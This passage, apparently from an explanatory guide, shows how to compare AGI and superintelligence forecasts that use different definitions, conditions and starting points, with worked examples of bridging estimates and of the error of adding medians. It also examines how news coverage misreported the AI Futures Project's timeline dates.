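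The formula also requires agreement that the event hasn't happened. After the claims about GPT-6 Astra, some people wouldn't remove any probability, because they think AGI arrived on time. Whether it did should depend on the forecast's own resolution criteria.

### Assumptions about the world

Some forecasts assume something about the world besides the arrival of AGI. If C is the assumption and c is the chance that it holds, then

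F(t) = c × P(T ≤ t, if C holds) + (1 − c) × P(T ≤ t, if C fails).

A reader needs c and both forecasts to remove an assumption. The panel's condition was easy to remove because the experts had estimated q and the second term is zero. The second term is zero because if the panel doesn't agree before 2100, it can't have agreed by 2050.

The HLMI question in the AI Impacts surveys assumed no major disruption to science. Nobody asked the researchers how likely such a disruption was, or when they would expect HLMI if one happened. A reader can still supply her own estimate of c, the chance of no disruption. If she puts it at 90% for the period before 2047, the unconditional chance of HLMI by that year is at least 0.9 × 50% = 45%, and at most 45% + 10% = 55%. If disruption could only delay HLMI, the upper limit is 50%. The range is narrow enough to be useful, but anyone recording it should note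 that it combines the researchers' forecast with the reader's. She would also need a different c for each date, since there is more time for a disruption before 2100 than before 2047.

An assumption that probably won't hold is much harder to remove. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the AI 2027 team's latest forecasts, which are conditional on AI going "as fast as is technically feasible". Laws, shortages of investment or a company's own caution could break that condition. Suppose that a forecast under this assumption gives AGI a 60% chance by some date, and that a reader thinks the assumption has a 20% chance of holding. The unconditional chance could then be anywhere from 12% to 92%, because the forecast doesn't cover the 80% chance that the assumption fails. It is better to leave the figure as it is and flag the assumption.

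Such a figure is a ceiling if the forecasters imagined the world they expect with the obstacles removed, because obstacles can only delay AGI. The range would then narrow to between 12% and 60%. But the figure may not be a ceiling if the forecasters considered only the futures in which nobody slows AI down. Governments may be most likely to intervene when AGI looks close, so the futures without intervention could include many in which AI was progressing too slowly to worry anyone.

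## Comparing forecasts whose definitions still differ

Two forecasts in the same form can still describe different events, and arithmetic alone can't convert the probability of one event into the probability of the other. Sometimes a reader can deduce which event has to come first, but they still need an estimate of how likely the harder event is once the easier one has happened.

### What logic alone allows

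Suppose that event A can't happen unless event B has happened as well. Any future in which A has arrived by year t is then also a future in which B has arrived, so

P(A by t) ≤ P(B by t).

A forecaster whose answers obey this rule is coherent. Her curve for A never rises above her curve for B, so her median for A, the date when the curve reaches 50%, is no earlier than her median for B.

For example, a machine that meets the AI Impacts definition of HLMI by doing "every task" also meets the definition in Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey, which requires it to carry out "most human professions". Both surveys told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. In the older survey, reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), the median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040 among all respondents and 2050 among a group of the most-cited AI researchers.

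AI Impacts' December 2024 respondents gave 2042 for the harder event. If their forecasts were coherent, their date for the easier event would be 2042 or earlier, at least eight years before the most-cited researchers' 2050. The two groups therefore disagree, even though they answered different questions. The eight-year gap is approximate because Müller and Bostrom took the median of people's years, while AI Impacts averaged fitted curves. The comparison with all of the older survey's respondents is inconclusive, because they gave 2040 and "2042 or earlier" could fall on either side of that.

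The ordering is most informative when the harder event has the earlier date, as it does here, because if the harder event had the later date, the difference in definitions might explain the whole gap.

A system can meet the harder of two definitions without meeting the easier one. Sarma and colleagues list "Top human-Expert Dominating AI", which matches or exceeds the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, and describe it as a higher bar than "most human professions". The human standard is certainly higher, but the definition covers only cognitive work, and many professions are manual. Software that outperformed every lawyer and physicist could therefore meet it and still not meet the "most human professions" definition.

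Metaculus' question about the first general AI system and the LEAP panel's question about AGI could also be settled in either order. Only Metaculus requires a robot to assemble a model car, as Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* sets out, and only the panel's definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation and limits the cost. An expensive system that builds the car and passes the exams could settle Metaculus' question decades before the panel's, while a cheap system without a robot body could settle the panel's first.

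Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasting platforms probably give earlier dates than surveys partly because platforms have to choose concrete criteria, and narrower criteria are easier to meet. That is a reasonable expectation for most questions, but it does not necessarily hold, because a single awkward test, such as the model car, can make narrow criteria harder to meet than broad ones.

The implication also has to hold between how the questions resolve, not just between their definitions. A panel could vote that AGI exists before any system meets the question's definition, so that question might resolve first even if every system that met the definition could also build the Ferrari.

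### The bridging formula

When A can't happen without B, the rules of probability give

P(A by t) = P(B by t) × P(A by t, given B by t).

The last term is the bridging estimate. Consider two hypothetical forecasters and two events: AI that can do most office jobs (easier) and AI that can do every office job (harder). Ines gives the easier event a 60% chance by 2030. She also thinks that if it has happened by then, there is a one in three chance that the harder event has too. Jonas gives only one figure, 20% for the harder event by 2030. Ines's chance for the harder event is

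60% × 1/3 = 20%,

so she and Jonas agree, although their headline figures are 60% and 20%.

Without the bridging estimate, Ines's chance for the harder event could be anything from 0% to 60%. Jonas's 20% would be compatible with her forecast, as would 5% or 55%. Only a figure above 60% would prove that they disagree. Averaging the two headline figures would be worse than keeping them separate, because the result, 40%, is not what either of them thinks about either event.

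Both parts of the bridging estimate refer to the same date. Ines's one in three is the chance that the harder event has happened by 2030, not that it will happen eventually. It allows for the easier event arriving in late 2030, too late for the harder one to follow by the deadline. The same estimate would probably be too low for 2045.

If A can happen without B, the formula needs a second term:

P(A by t) = P(B by t) × P(A by t, given B by t) + P(not B by t) × P(A by t, given not B by t).

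Metaculus and the panel need this version. In late October 2025, Metaculus' users gave the first general AI system a 75% chance by June 2045, according to the page for Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), which also displays the harder question. The panel's experts, asked in spring 2026, gave their own event about 31% by 2045 after removing the condition. Let x be the chance that the panel's event has happened by 2045 if Metaculus' has, and suppose that the chance is 10% if Metaculus' hasn't. The two forecasts agree if

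31% = 75% × x + 25% × 10%,

which makes x 38%. A reader who thinks x is about 40% has no evidence here that the users and the experts disagree. One who thinks it is 80% should expect Metaculus' users to give the panel's event at least 60%, about twice the experts' figure. Solving for the value at which two forecasts agree is often easier than estimating x directly, because the reader only has to judge whether that value is plausible.

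### Where bridging estimates come from

The best source for a bridging estimate is the same forecaster's answers to both questions. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports a survey that participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament completed afterwards. They estimated the chance that AGI would arrive by 2070, with AGI defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or that transforms the economy just as profoundly. They also estimated the chance of "transformative AI", defined as a year in which world output exceeds its previous record by more than 15%. Dividing the median for transformative AI by the median for AGI gives an implied bridging estimate.

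| Group | AGI by 2070 | Growth above 15% by 2070 | Implied bridging estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 13% | 3.8% | 29% |
| All experts | 25% | 16% | 64% |
| AI experts | 20% | 15% | 75% |

The division assumes that growth this fast can't happen without AGI. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the definition of "transformative AI" used here, which doesn't mention AI. Dividing medians is also only approximate, as it was for the panel of three in the previous section. Even so, the groups seem to disagree about what AGI would do to the economy as well as when it will arrive, so borrowing a bridging estimate from another group is risky. Multiplying the experts' 25% by the superforecasters' 29% would give a 7% chance of explosive growth, less than half of the 16% that the experts gave.

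Two published distributions can sometimes put an upper limit on the chance of one event given another. In late October 2025, Metaculus' median for weakly general AI was 17 October 2027, and the first quartile for the harder question was a year later. The easier event therefore had a 50% chance of happening by the median date, and the harder one at most 25%. The chance of the harder event by that date, given the easier one, was at most 25 ÷ 50, or one half. This holds even though the harder question doesn't strictly contain the easier one, because the chance of both events can't exceed the chance of the harder one.

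Another source is a question written to connect the two events. The Manifold market on whether Metaculus' general-AI question is too weak gave a 76% chance that the system settling it would not deserve to be called AGI, which leaves 24% that it would. Metaculus' median for its question was June 2033, so the chance that such a system settles it by then and deserves the name is

50% × 24% = 12%.

But this is only a minimum for the chance of AGI by June 2033. If an inadequate system resolved Metaculus' question in 2029, a better one would have four more years to appear. If true AGI would also pass Metaculus' tests, the maximum is 50%. The market is also thinly traded, and its price dates from about six months after the Metaculus figure. Its creator may resolve it to a percentage if he is unsure, so the price isn't exactly a probability. A better question would set a deadline for both events: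 if Metaculus' question has resolved by the end of 2033, will AGI exist by then?

If neither source exists, the comparer has to supply the estimate. It helps to list what the harder definition adds and to estimate each addition on the assumption that the earlier ones have been met. Suppose that the easier event is AI that can do most office jobs, and the harder one adds three requirements:

- it can do every office job (50%);
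- it costs less than a set limit, given that it can do every office job (80%);
- it is on sale, given both of the above (90%).

The bridging estimate is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 36%. A common mistake is to use an added requirement's overall chance instead of its chance given the earlier requirements. If someone put the overall chance of cheap AI at 40% and used that for the cost limit, the result would fall to 18%. But AI good enough for every office job would probably exist only if AI had improved a lot, which would make lower costs more likely. Long lists of requirements also tend to lower the result, since people seldom give any requirement a 100% chance.

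### Reporting the uncertainty

A bridging estimate is usually much less certain than the forecasts it connects, so the converted figure should be a range. If a comparer puts the bridging estimate for Ines between 20% and 50%, her converted forecast for the harder event lies between 12% and 30%. If Ines's own figure were also vague, say 50% to 70%, the range would widen to 10–35%.

This range describes how unsure the comparer is about what Ines would say. It isn't Ines's uncertainty about AI, which her 60% already expresses. The record should keep the two apart, along with the limits that logic sets:

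| Entry | Ines, AI that can do every office job by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Original figure | 60%, for most office jobs |
| Logical limits | 0% to 60% |
| Bridging estimate | 20% to 50%, the comparer's judgment |
| Converted figure | 12% to 30% |

Jonas's 20% falls inside the range, so there is no sign that he disagrees with Ines. A third forecaster, Kira, gives the harder event 45%, which is within the logical limits but outside the converted range. She and Ines would agree only if the bridging estimate were 45 ÷ 60 = 75%. Anyone who thinks 75% is reasonable can reject the comparer's conclusion that they disagree without redoing the work.

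### How published comparisons handle definitions

Hadshar orders the definitions by strictness. Her table lists forecasts by year, including some from the XPT, Metaculus, surveys and individuals, and notes beneath it explain which criteria are stricter. She describes the XPT's question about "advanced AI" as stricter than Metaculus' question about weakly general AI but less strict than its question about general AI. The XPT superforecasters' median for advanced AI was 2060. When the tournament closed on 31 October 2022, Metaculus' medians were 2028 for weakly general AI and 2040 for general AI.

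The notes make these dates much more useful. The 32-year gap between 2028 and 2060 could be due entirely to a stricter definition. But superforecasters who gave 2060 for advanced AI should give 2060 or later for general AI, which is at least 20 years after Metaculus's date of 2040. Experts in the tournament gave 2046 for advanced AI, so by the same reasoning their date for general AI should be at least six years later than Metaculus's.

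The ordering isn't quite strict, however. Hadshar says that the XPT question has only some of the harder Metaculus question's criteria. But the XPT question also includes the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which the harder Metaculus question leaves out, so a system could build the car without ever learning the game. The 20-year minimum would fail if forecasters thought that the game requirement would delay advanced AI by decades, which seems unlikely.

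Another of Hadshar's comparisons uses Cotra's biological anchors model, which gives a median of about 2080 for transformative AI when some of its inputs are taken from the superforecasters' answers. Hadshar assumes that machines able to do every task are a higher bar, and concludes that the superforecasters' median for them would be later than 2080. Surveys of researchers give medians between 2060 and 2068. But the superforecasters didn't choose all of the model's inputs, and when asked directly they gave a 3.8% chance of transformative AI by 2070, while the model gives about 35%. The direct question defined transformative AI by economic growth, which may explain part of the difference.

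The table also mixes dates, with some entries coming from surveys several years older than the tournament. The forecast from Samotsvety, a team with a strong forecasting record, dates from January 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Samotsvety gave a 63% chance that by 2050 a system would pass an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human with access to experts. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* thought that the XPT and Samotsvety forecasts were hard to compare directly, but that the gap was large enough to suggest a big disagreement if both groups answered the same question. The commenter expected the size of that disagreement to be hard to work out, and doing so requires a bridging estimate.

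FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasting tools, puts 15 forecasters on one chart in *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) instead of ordering their definitions. The chart uses an "overlapping" definition: AI can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people. FutureSearch admits that attributing this definition to some of the forecasters is "a bit of a stretch", but it included everyone it judged close enough to be informative.

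This approach works best for changes over time. If each forecaster keeps the same definition, comparing her forecast with her earlier ones removes the problem of differing definitions. FutureSearch found that most of the forecasters moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025, that only Benjamin Todd did so during 2025, and that everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier. The direction of these changes can be right even if the 15 forecasters mean different things by AGI.

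The chart doesn't reliably show who expects AGI sooner. It includes the Metaculus community, but neither of Metaculus' long-running questions is about labour or sets a cost limit. FutureSearch's title also refers to "all" cognitive labour, while its definition refers to "most". Ines' forecast was 20% with one of those words and 60% with the other. FutureSearch rounds the date of each forecast to one of four points, so a forecast from January 2026 can appear under "late 2025". The chart also leaves out people who rarely publish precise forecasts or rarely update them, so its pattern may not hold for the field.

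Even a single forecaster may change definitions between forecasts. Cotra's median for transformative AI moved from about 2050 in her 2020 report to 2040 two years later. Epoch AI lists a lower bar for what counts as transformative among her reasons, so the new definition may account for part of the ten-year change.

A third approach is to sort forecasts by method. Epoch AI's literature review separates five models from five judgments by individuals or groups, and combines each set using weights from eight Epoch staff members.

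| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2089 |
| Judgments | 25% | 57% | 88% | 2045 |

Separating the models from people's overall judgments shows that the judgments gave early arrival a much higher probability than the models available to them did. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters either relied on information outside the models or trusted the models but chose different inputs. The gap in 2050 isn't mainly due to the averaging method. Epoch AI used an ordinary weighted average for the models and the geometric mean of the odds for the judgments, but an ordinary average of the judgments would also give about 57%.

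The weights matter more. One staff member gave the biological anchors model 83% of the weight, and another gave it 14%. The first person's weights would put the models' combined chance for 2050 at about 41%, and the second's would put it at about 16%, so the 27% figure depends heavily on whom Epoch AI asked.

Sorting forecasts by method also leaves different definitions within each set. The judgment-based forecasts include both Samotsvety's, which uses a Turing test, and AI Impacts', which uses "every task". One of the models forecasts when the technology to simulate a whole human brain will exist, which Epoch AI notes isn't necessary for transformative AI. If affordable brain simulation would be transformative by itself, transformative AI would arrive no later than that technology, so anyone who accepted the model's 88% by 2100 would have to give transformative AI at least 88% by then. Averaging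 the 88% with the other figures treats this minimum as a direct forecast.

The models and the forecasters' judgments are also not independent. Forecasters may have taken the models into account, and teams in the XPT cited Cotra, Karnofsky, Metaculus and the AI Impacts survey in their reasoning. Agreement between a model and a forecaster's judgment is weaker confirmation if the forecaster had read the model.

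### When forecasters break the ordering

All of these limits assume coherent forecasters, but real answers often aren't coherent. In the survey after the XPT, experts gave a median 16% chance of growth above 15% by 2070, but only 10% by 2100. The medians for AI experts were 15% and 5%. The probability by 2100 can't be lower, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. If the same people answered both questions, at least some of them must have given a lower probability for 2100, because otherwise the median couldn't have fallen.

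A bridging calculation can expose the problem. Dividing the experts' 16% by their 10% gives 160%, an impossible probability. Any result above 100% rules the answers out as a bridge, though a result below 100% doesn't prove that they are coherent.

Superforecasters gave a 21% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, but only a 13% chance of AGI itself by 2070. These forecasts could be consistent if they expected Bostrom to accept something less than cheap AI that can fully replace human labour. Hadshar nevertheless describes the forecasters' views as inconsistent, and other answers support her. About 36% of experts gave AGI by 2070 at least an even chance, while about 61% agreed or strongly agreed that it would arise by the end of 2072, a difference that two extra years can hardly explain.

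Markets can also give an earlier date for a definition that seems more demanding. Manifold's *AGI When?*, which is about a high-quality adversarial Turing test, had an expected year of 2046. Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question requires an adversarial Turing test and three other achievements, yet its expected year was about 2036. We therefore can't assume that prices on the same site are consistent with each other. This doesn't show that any one person held inconsistent beliefs, because the two markets have different traders and cover different periods, and the first may require a stricter Turing test.

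The most serious warning is the gap between the dates given for tasks and for occupations in the AI Impacts surveys. The earlier conclusion that the researchers of 2024 would date "most human professions" to 2042 or before assumes that their forecasts are consistent with one another. If AI Impacts had asked them about professions, that word might have led them to give a much later date, as "occupations" did.

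## Comparing superintelligence forecasts

Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive work. Anyone who forecasts it has to settle everything that an AGI forecast leaves open, and also how far the AI must surpass people. Many forecasters give a year for AGI and the number of years from then to superintelligence, and readers often combine the two incorrectly.

### Better than whom, and by how much

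Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Morris and colleagues use "artificial superintelligence" for the top level of their "Levels of AGI", where a general system outperforms 100% of people. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which it describes as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the team behind *AI 2027*, is the only one of the four to quantify how far superintelligence exceeds human ability.

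| Definition | Compared with | By how much | At what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | "Humans" | Greatly | Virtually all domains of interest |
| Morris and colleagues, top level | Every individual | Any margin | Most cognitive tasks |
| October 2025 statement | "All humans" | Significantly | Essentially all cognitive tasks |
| AI Futures Project | The best humans | Twice the gap between the median professional and the best | Virtually all cognitive tasks |

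Suppose a forecaster expects AI to slightly outperform the best experts in 2030 and to far outperform them by 2034. She then expects superintelligence in 2030 by the DeepMind scale and in about 2034 by the other three definitions.

The AI Futures Project's margin is twice the gap between the median professional and the best human, and its size depends on the scale used. If the median professional scores 50 on a test and the best human scores 80, superintelligence starts at 80 + 2 × 30 = 140. The same method can fail when the measure is time. If the best researcher solves a problem in 10 days and the median professional takes 40, the gap is 30 days, so a superintelligence would have to finish 60 days sooner than the best researcher, which is impossible. If the gap is instead expressed as a ratio, the best researcher is four times as fast as the median professional. Doubling that gap means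 applying the factor of four twice, so a superintelligence would be 16 times as fast as the best researcher and finish in 15 hours. Two people using this definition could therefore disagree about whether a system qualifies, even when they are looking at the same results.

"All humans" can mean each person separately or everyone working together. In a 1998 paper, Bostrom compared superintelligence with "the best human brains" and said that companies and the scientific community don't count as superintelligences. Elon Musk gave a date for each reading in March 2024, when he posted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 and smarter than all humans combined by 2029. A report of when Musk expects superintelligence could fairly give either year.

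The collective standard also depends on computing power. An AI that outperforms each engineer at a chipmaker might still design a new chip more slowly than the whole company, unless there is enough computing power to run thousands of copies of the AI.

### The AI Futures ladder

The AI Futures Project mostly avoids the word "AGI" and forecasts a series of milestones, each harder than the last. These are the main ones:

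| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated coder (AC) | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | AI can do all AI research and development, and chooses research directions and experiments as well as the top human researcher |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
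| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | AI exceeds the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) gives median forecasts for the automated coder of mid-2028 from Daniel Kokotajlo and mid-2030 from Eli Lifland. Their medians for TED-AI had moved about a year and a half earlier since the winter, which puts them at roughly mid-2029 and mid-2033.

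The team revised its forecasts again in November, as quoted in thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. All of its forecasters think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027, and they give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

None of these is a date for superintelligence. But ASI can't arrive before TED-AI, so a forecaster who gives TED-AI a 35% chance of arriving before 2028 can give ASI at most a 35% chance of arriving by then.

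Kokotajlo's own record shows how easily different milestones can be treated as one. The AI Futures Project has published a history of his "AGI" medians in which the November 2020 entry is for the "point of no return", the November 2023 entry is for the automation of 99% of fully remote jobs, and the April 2025 entry is for the "intelligence explosion", the period when AI rapidly improves itself. The team is open about this and quotes the original words, but part of the movement in the graph may come from changes in the event being forecast.

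### How one milestone's date became another's

The team published its new model at the end of December 2025, and news outlets covered it in January as a delay to the *AI 2027* scenario. Several outlets compared the most likely year from the old forecast with medians from later ones, and also attached dates to the wrong event.

The clearest example is in the Japanese technology press. 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, reports that the model puts the automated coder in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034. The headline, which translates as "Will AGI come in 2031 and ASI in 2034?", uses the automated coder's date for AGI. The article is more careful, describing May 2031 as the time when AGI-like abilities would start to appear and warning that the dates are only representative values. But Lifland's median for AGI, in the sense of TED-AI, was January 2035, more than three and a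 half years after May 2031.

The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* mentions the model's milestones, including automated coding and superintelligence, and quotes Kokotajlo as saying "around 2030" without specifying that he meant AGI. It later gives 2034 as the revised prediction for superintelligence. A reader could easily conclude that Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2030, or that 2034 was his figure.

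The 2034 date came from running the model once with each input set to Lifland's median, and it wasn't his forecast. It falls about half a year before his median for TED-AI, and he can't have expected AI to surpass the experts by a wide margin before it matched them. The AI Futures Project explains that a single run with median inputs can give quite a different date from the median of many runs with varied inputs. Lifland's personal median can differ from both, because he adjusts the model's results for things it leaves out.

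Some headlines gave a new timeline for humanity's destruction, which the model doesn't forecast. *The Guardian* wrote that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". Antena 3 titled its Romanian version of the story *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* ("The end is coming later, AI will no longer destroy the world soon"), although the article acknowledges that the new forecast has no date for humanity's destruction.

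| Date in the coverage | How readers could take it | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| May 2031 | AGI | The automated coder, in one run with Lifland's inputs |
| "Around 2030" | Superintelligence | AGI, in Kokotajlo's own view |
| 2034 | Kokotajlo's date for superintelligence | Superintelligence, in one run with Lifland's inputs |
| 2034 | The end of humanity | Not a forecast of that event |

The team wrote to the publications it had criticised. According to a comment under the AI Futures Project's correction, only one replied, and it denied that anything was wrong with its article.

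Readers could make a similar mistake with the team's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction, so 2040 isn't the team's forecast, and the change from 2027 to 2040 in the titles doesn't mean its forecast moved back 13 years.

### Forecasts given as a waiting time

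Many forecasters find it easier to estimate how long superintelligence would take once AGI exists. These forecasts are conditional, and each question measures the time from a different event.

| Question | The clock starts when | The clock stops when | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | A machine can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human | Machine intelligence "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" | 10% within 2 years, 75% within 30 |
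| AI Impacts, 2022 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers (HLMI) | Machine intelligence is vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% within 2 years, 60% within 30 |
| Metaculus | The first weakly general AI passes its four tests | An AI can do anything people could do in 2021 as well as the best of them | A number of months |
| Lifland, December 2025 | The automated coder arrives | ASI, as the AI Futures Project defines it | 30% within 1 year, 60% within 3 |

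(The survey answers are medians.)

The forecast time to superintelligence depends on the starting point. Suppose weakly general AI arrives in 2028, machines can carry out most professions in 2033 and every task in 2038, and superintelligence follows in 2040. Someone who predicted all of this would forecast 12 years from Metaculus' starting point, seven from Müller and Bostrom's and two from AI Impacts'. A reader who saw only those three numbers might think they came from people who strongly disagreed about how fast AI can improve itself.

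The finishing points also differ. Metaculus includes physical work, so a superintelligence has to match top athletes and cooks, although it may do this by designing robots. In the AI Impacts question, "vastly better" means vastly more capable or vastly cheaper, so falling prices alone could satisfy it. If the cost of running HLMI halved every year, it would fall by a factor of about a thousand in ten years, which many people would call vastly cheaper. The researchers' 60% for 30 years is surprisingly low if price counts, so many of them may have considered only capability or doubted that prices would fall for so long.

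It is tempting to attach a waiting time to the survey's date for the first event. In 2022, AI Impacts' respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2060, and 60% for superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI. That doesn't make 60% by 2090, because HLMI may arrive after 2060. If the wait doesn't depend on when HLMI arrives, the chance by 2090 is at least

50% × 60% = 30%.

The true figure would be higher because HLMI could arrive in, for example, 2065 and superintelligence could follow within 25 years. Calculating it would require the full distribution of the waiting time, but the survey covered only two points.

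Lifland's forecast of the time from the automated coder to ASI is shorter than his own model's. With his inputs, the model gave a 26% chance that this would take less than a year and a 43% chance that it would take less than three. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. A date based on "the AI Futures takeoff forecast" could use either pair of figures.

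The wait also has to start from the same milestone as the date it is added to. Lifland's wait starts at the automated coder, so a reader who added it to his date for TED-AI would count the years between those two milestones twice.

### Why the medians can't be added

Suppose that the starting points do match, and a forecaster gives these probabilities:

- AGI arrives in 2028 (40%), 2032 (20%) or 2045 (40%);
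- superintelligence follows after 1 year (60%) or 10 years (40%).

Her median for AGI is 2032 and her median wait is one year, which add up to 2033. To find the real median, we have to combine every arrival year with every wait. Assuming that the wait is independent of the year in which AGI arrives, we can multiply the probabilities:

| AGI | Wait | Superintelligence | Probability | Cumulative probability |
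|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 1 year | 2029 | 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% | 24% |
| 2032 | 1 year | 2033 | 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% | 36% |
| 2028 | 10 years | 2038 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% | 52% |
| 2032 | 10 years | 2042 | 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% | 60% |
| 2045 | 1 year | 2046 | 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% | 84% |
| 2045 | 10 years | 2055 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% | 100% |

Her median date for superintelligence is 2038, five years later than the sum of her two distributions' medians, 2033. She gives superintelligence a 36% chance by 2033. The dates differ because both distributions have long right tails, which their medians don't reflect.

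If the arrival date of AGI and the wait from AGI to superintelligence are independent, the probability that superintelligence arrives by the sum of their medians is between 25% and 75%. AGI arrives by its median date half the time, and the wait is no longer than its median half the time, so there is at least a 25% chance that both happen and superintelligence arrives by the summed date. There is also a 25% chance that both run late and superintelligence arrives after that date, assuming that each median splits its distribution exactly in half.

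The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gives a two-part forecast in *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten. He first gives a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 for AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He then gives a 25% chance that it would take less than three more years for AI to actually do half of those jobs, and a 50% chance that it would take less than ten. Adding the medians gives 2044, but if the two parts are independent, his chance of AI doing half of those jobs by 2044 could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. It is probably below 50%, because both parts have long tails toward later dates. The second part is about how quickly employers adopt AI, so 2044 wouldn't be a date for superintelligence even if adding the medians were valid.

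### If early AGI goes with a short wait

The date of AGI and the wait from AGI to superintelligence may well not be independent. If AGI turns out to be easy to build, superintelligence may be easy too, so an early AGI would tend to be followed by a short wait. At one extreme, superintelligence always comes one year after AGI if AGI arrives in 2028 or 2032, and ten years after if it arrives in 2045. At the other extreme, the wait is always ten years for AGI in 2028 and one year for the two later dates. The separate probabilities of each AGI date and each wait stay the same throughout.

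| Superintelligence | Independent | Early AGI, short wait | Early AGI, long wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by the end of 2030 | 24% | 40% | 0% |
| Median | 2038 | 2033 | 2038 |
| Chance after 2050 | 16% | 40% | 0% |

When early AGI goes with a short wait for superintelligence, adding the two medians gives the correct median date, 2033. The largest changes from the independent case are at the two extremes. The chance of superintelligence by 2030 rises from 24% to 40%, and the chance of a very late arrival rises from 16% to 40%. A government that knew only the two medians could underestimate the chances of both early and very late arrival.

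Forecasters disagree about how the date of AGI relates to the wait between AGI and superintelligence. In the AI Futures Project's model, earlier AGI goes with a shorter wait. The length of the wait depends heavily on how long AI takes to double the speed at which it advances research, and on whether each doubling takes more or less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take about 19 months when each takes 70% as long as the last, but 13 years when each takes 20% longer.

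The team's *AI 2027* model used roughly the first assumption. The new model produces the second with Lifland's median inputs, if AI improves only at choosing research directions and experiments. Growth in computing power makes the actual wait shorter. In 17% of the new model's simulations, the doublings speed up at least as quickly as in the *AI 2027* model. The share is 35% among simulations where AI can replace the best human coders as early as 2027.

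This result comes partly from an assumption the team built into its model, that AI which improves quickly at coding also tends to improve quickly at research. Kokotajlo isn't sure the pattern is right. He suggests that if AGI takes longer, companies will have accumulated so much computing power by then that the final stretch could be extremely fast, which is closer to the last column of the table.

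### Superintelligence "as soon as next year"

In November 2026, the American news site Defense One published Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026), with the headline that experts say superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". Like Dario Amodei's "as early as 2026", this gives the early end of a range and no probability, so people who put the chance at 3% and at 80% could both agree with the headline.

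A month earlier, NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away* reported on a talk by Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher. He forecast superintelligent AI in a year to 18 months, which from October 2026 means between October 2027 and spring 2028. The headline gave only the shorter figure. Turner also said that AI was already superintelligent in mathematics "in many ways" but still fell short in common sense. Because he used "superintelligent" both for a single field and for AI in general, someone quoting him could report either that superintelligence is a year away or that it is already here.

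Much of the alarm in November followed a report by the evaluation organisation METR on AI development at Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collects some of the reactions. Beside the AI Futures team's forecasts, they look like this:

| Who | Event | Probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion happens in 2027 | None; "it seems like" | None in the quoted sentence |
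| AI Futures team | A superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027 | "Likely" | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures team | TED-AI arrives before 2028 | 35–65% | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Ajeya Cotra, now at METR | "Extreme superintelligence" within a year | None; what some evidence "naively implies" | Taking that evidence at face value |
| Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member | Within six months, a disaster kills very large numbers of people or somebody overthrows the government | "A reasonable chance" | None |

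Only Cotra mentions superintelligence, and she describes what a simple reading of some evidence would imply, which is weaker than a forecast. Christiano's event and superintelligence could each occur without the other. Mother Jones reports that most people in this community still think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away.

Writers also use "superintelligence" to mean different things. When thezvi says there is a substantial chance of superintelligence in 2027, he means AI that can take over AI research or do all digital tasks. Those are the superhuman researcher and TED-AI, which the AI Futures Project places below superintelligence. He puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat "full superintelligence" that year as the baseline. He and the project's team appear to disagree about the superhuman researcher,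 though some of the difference may arise because he seems to allow for a slowdown.

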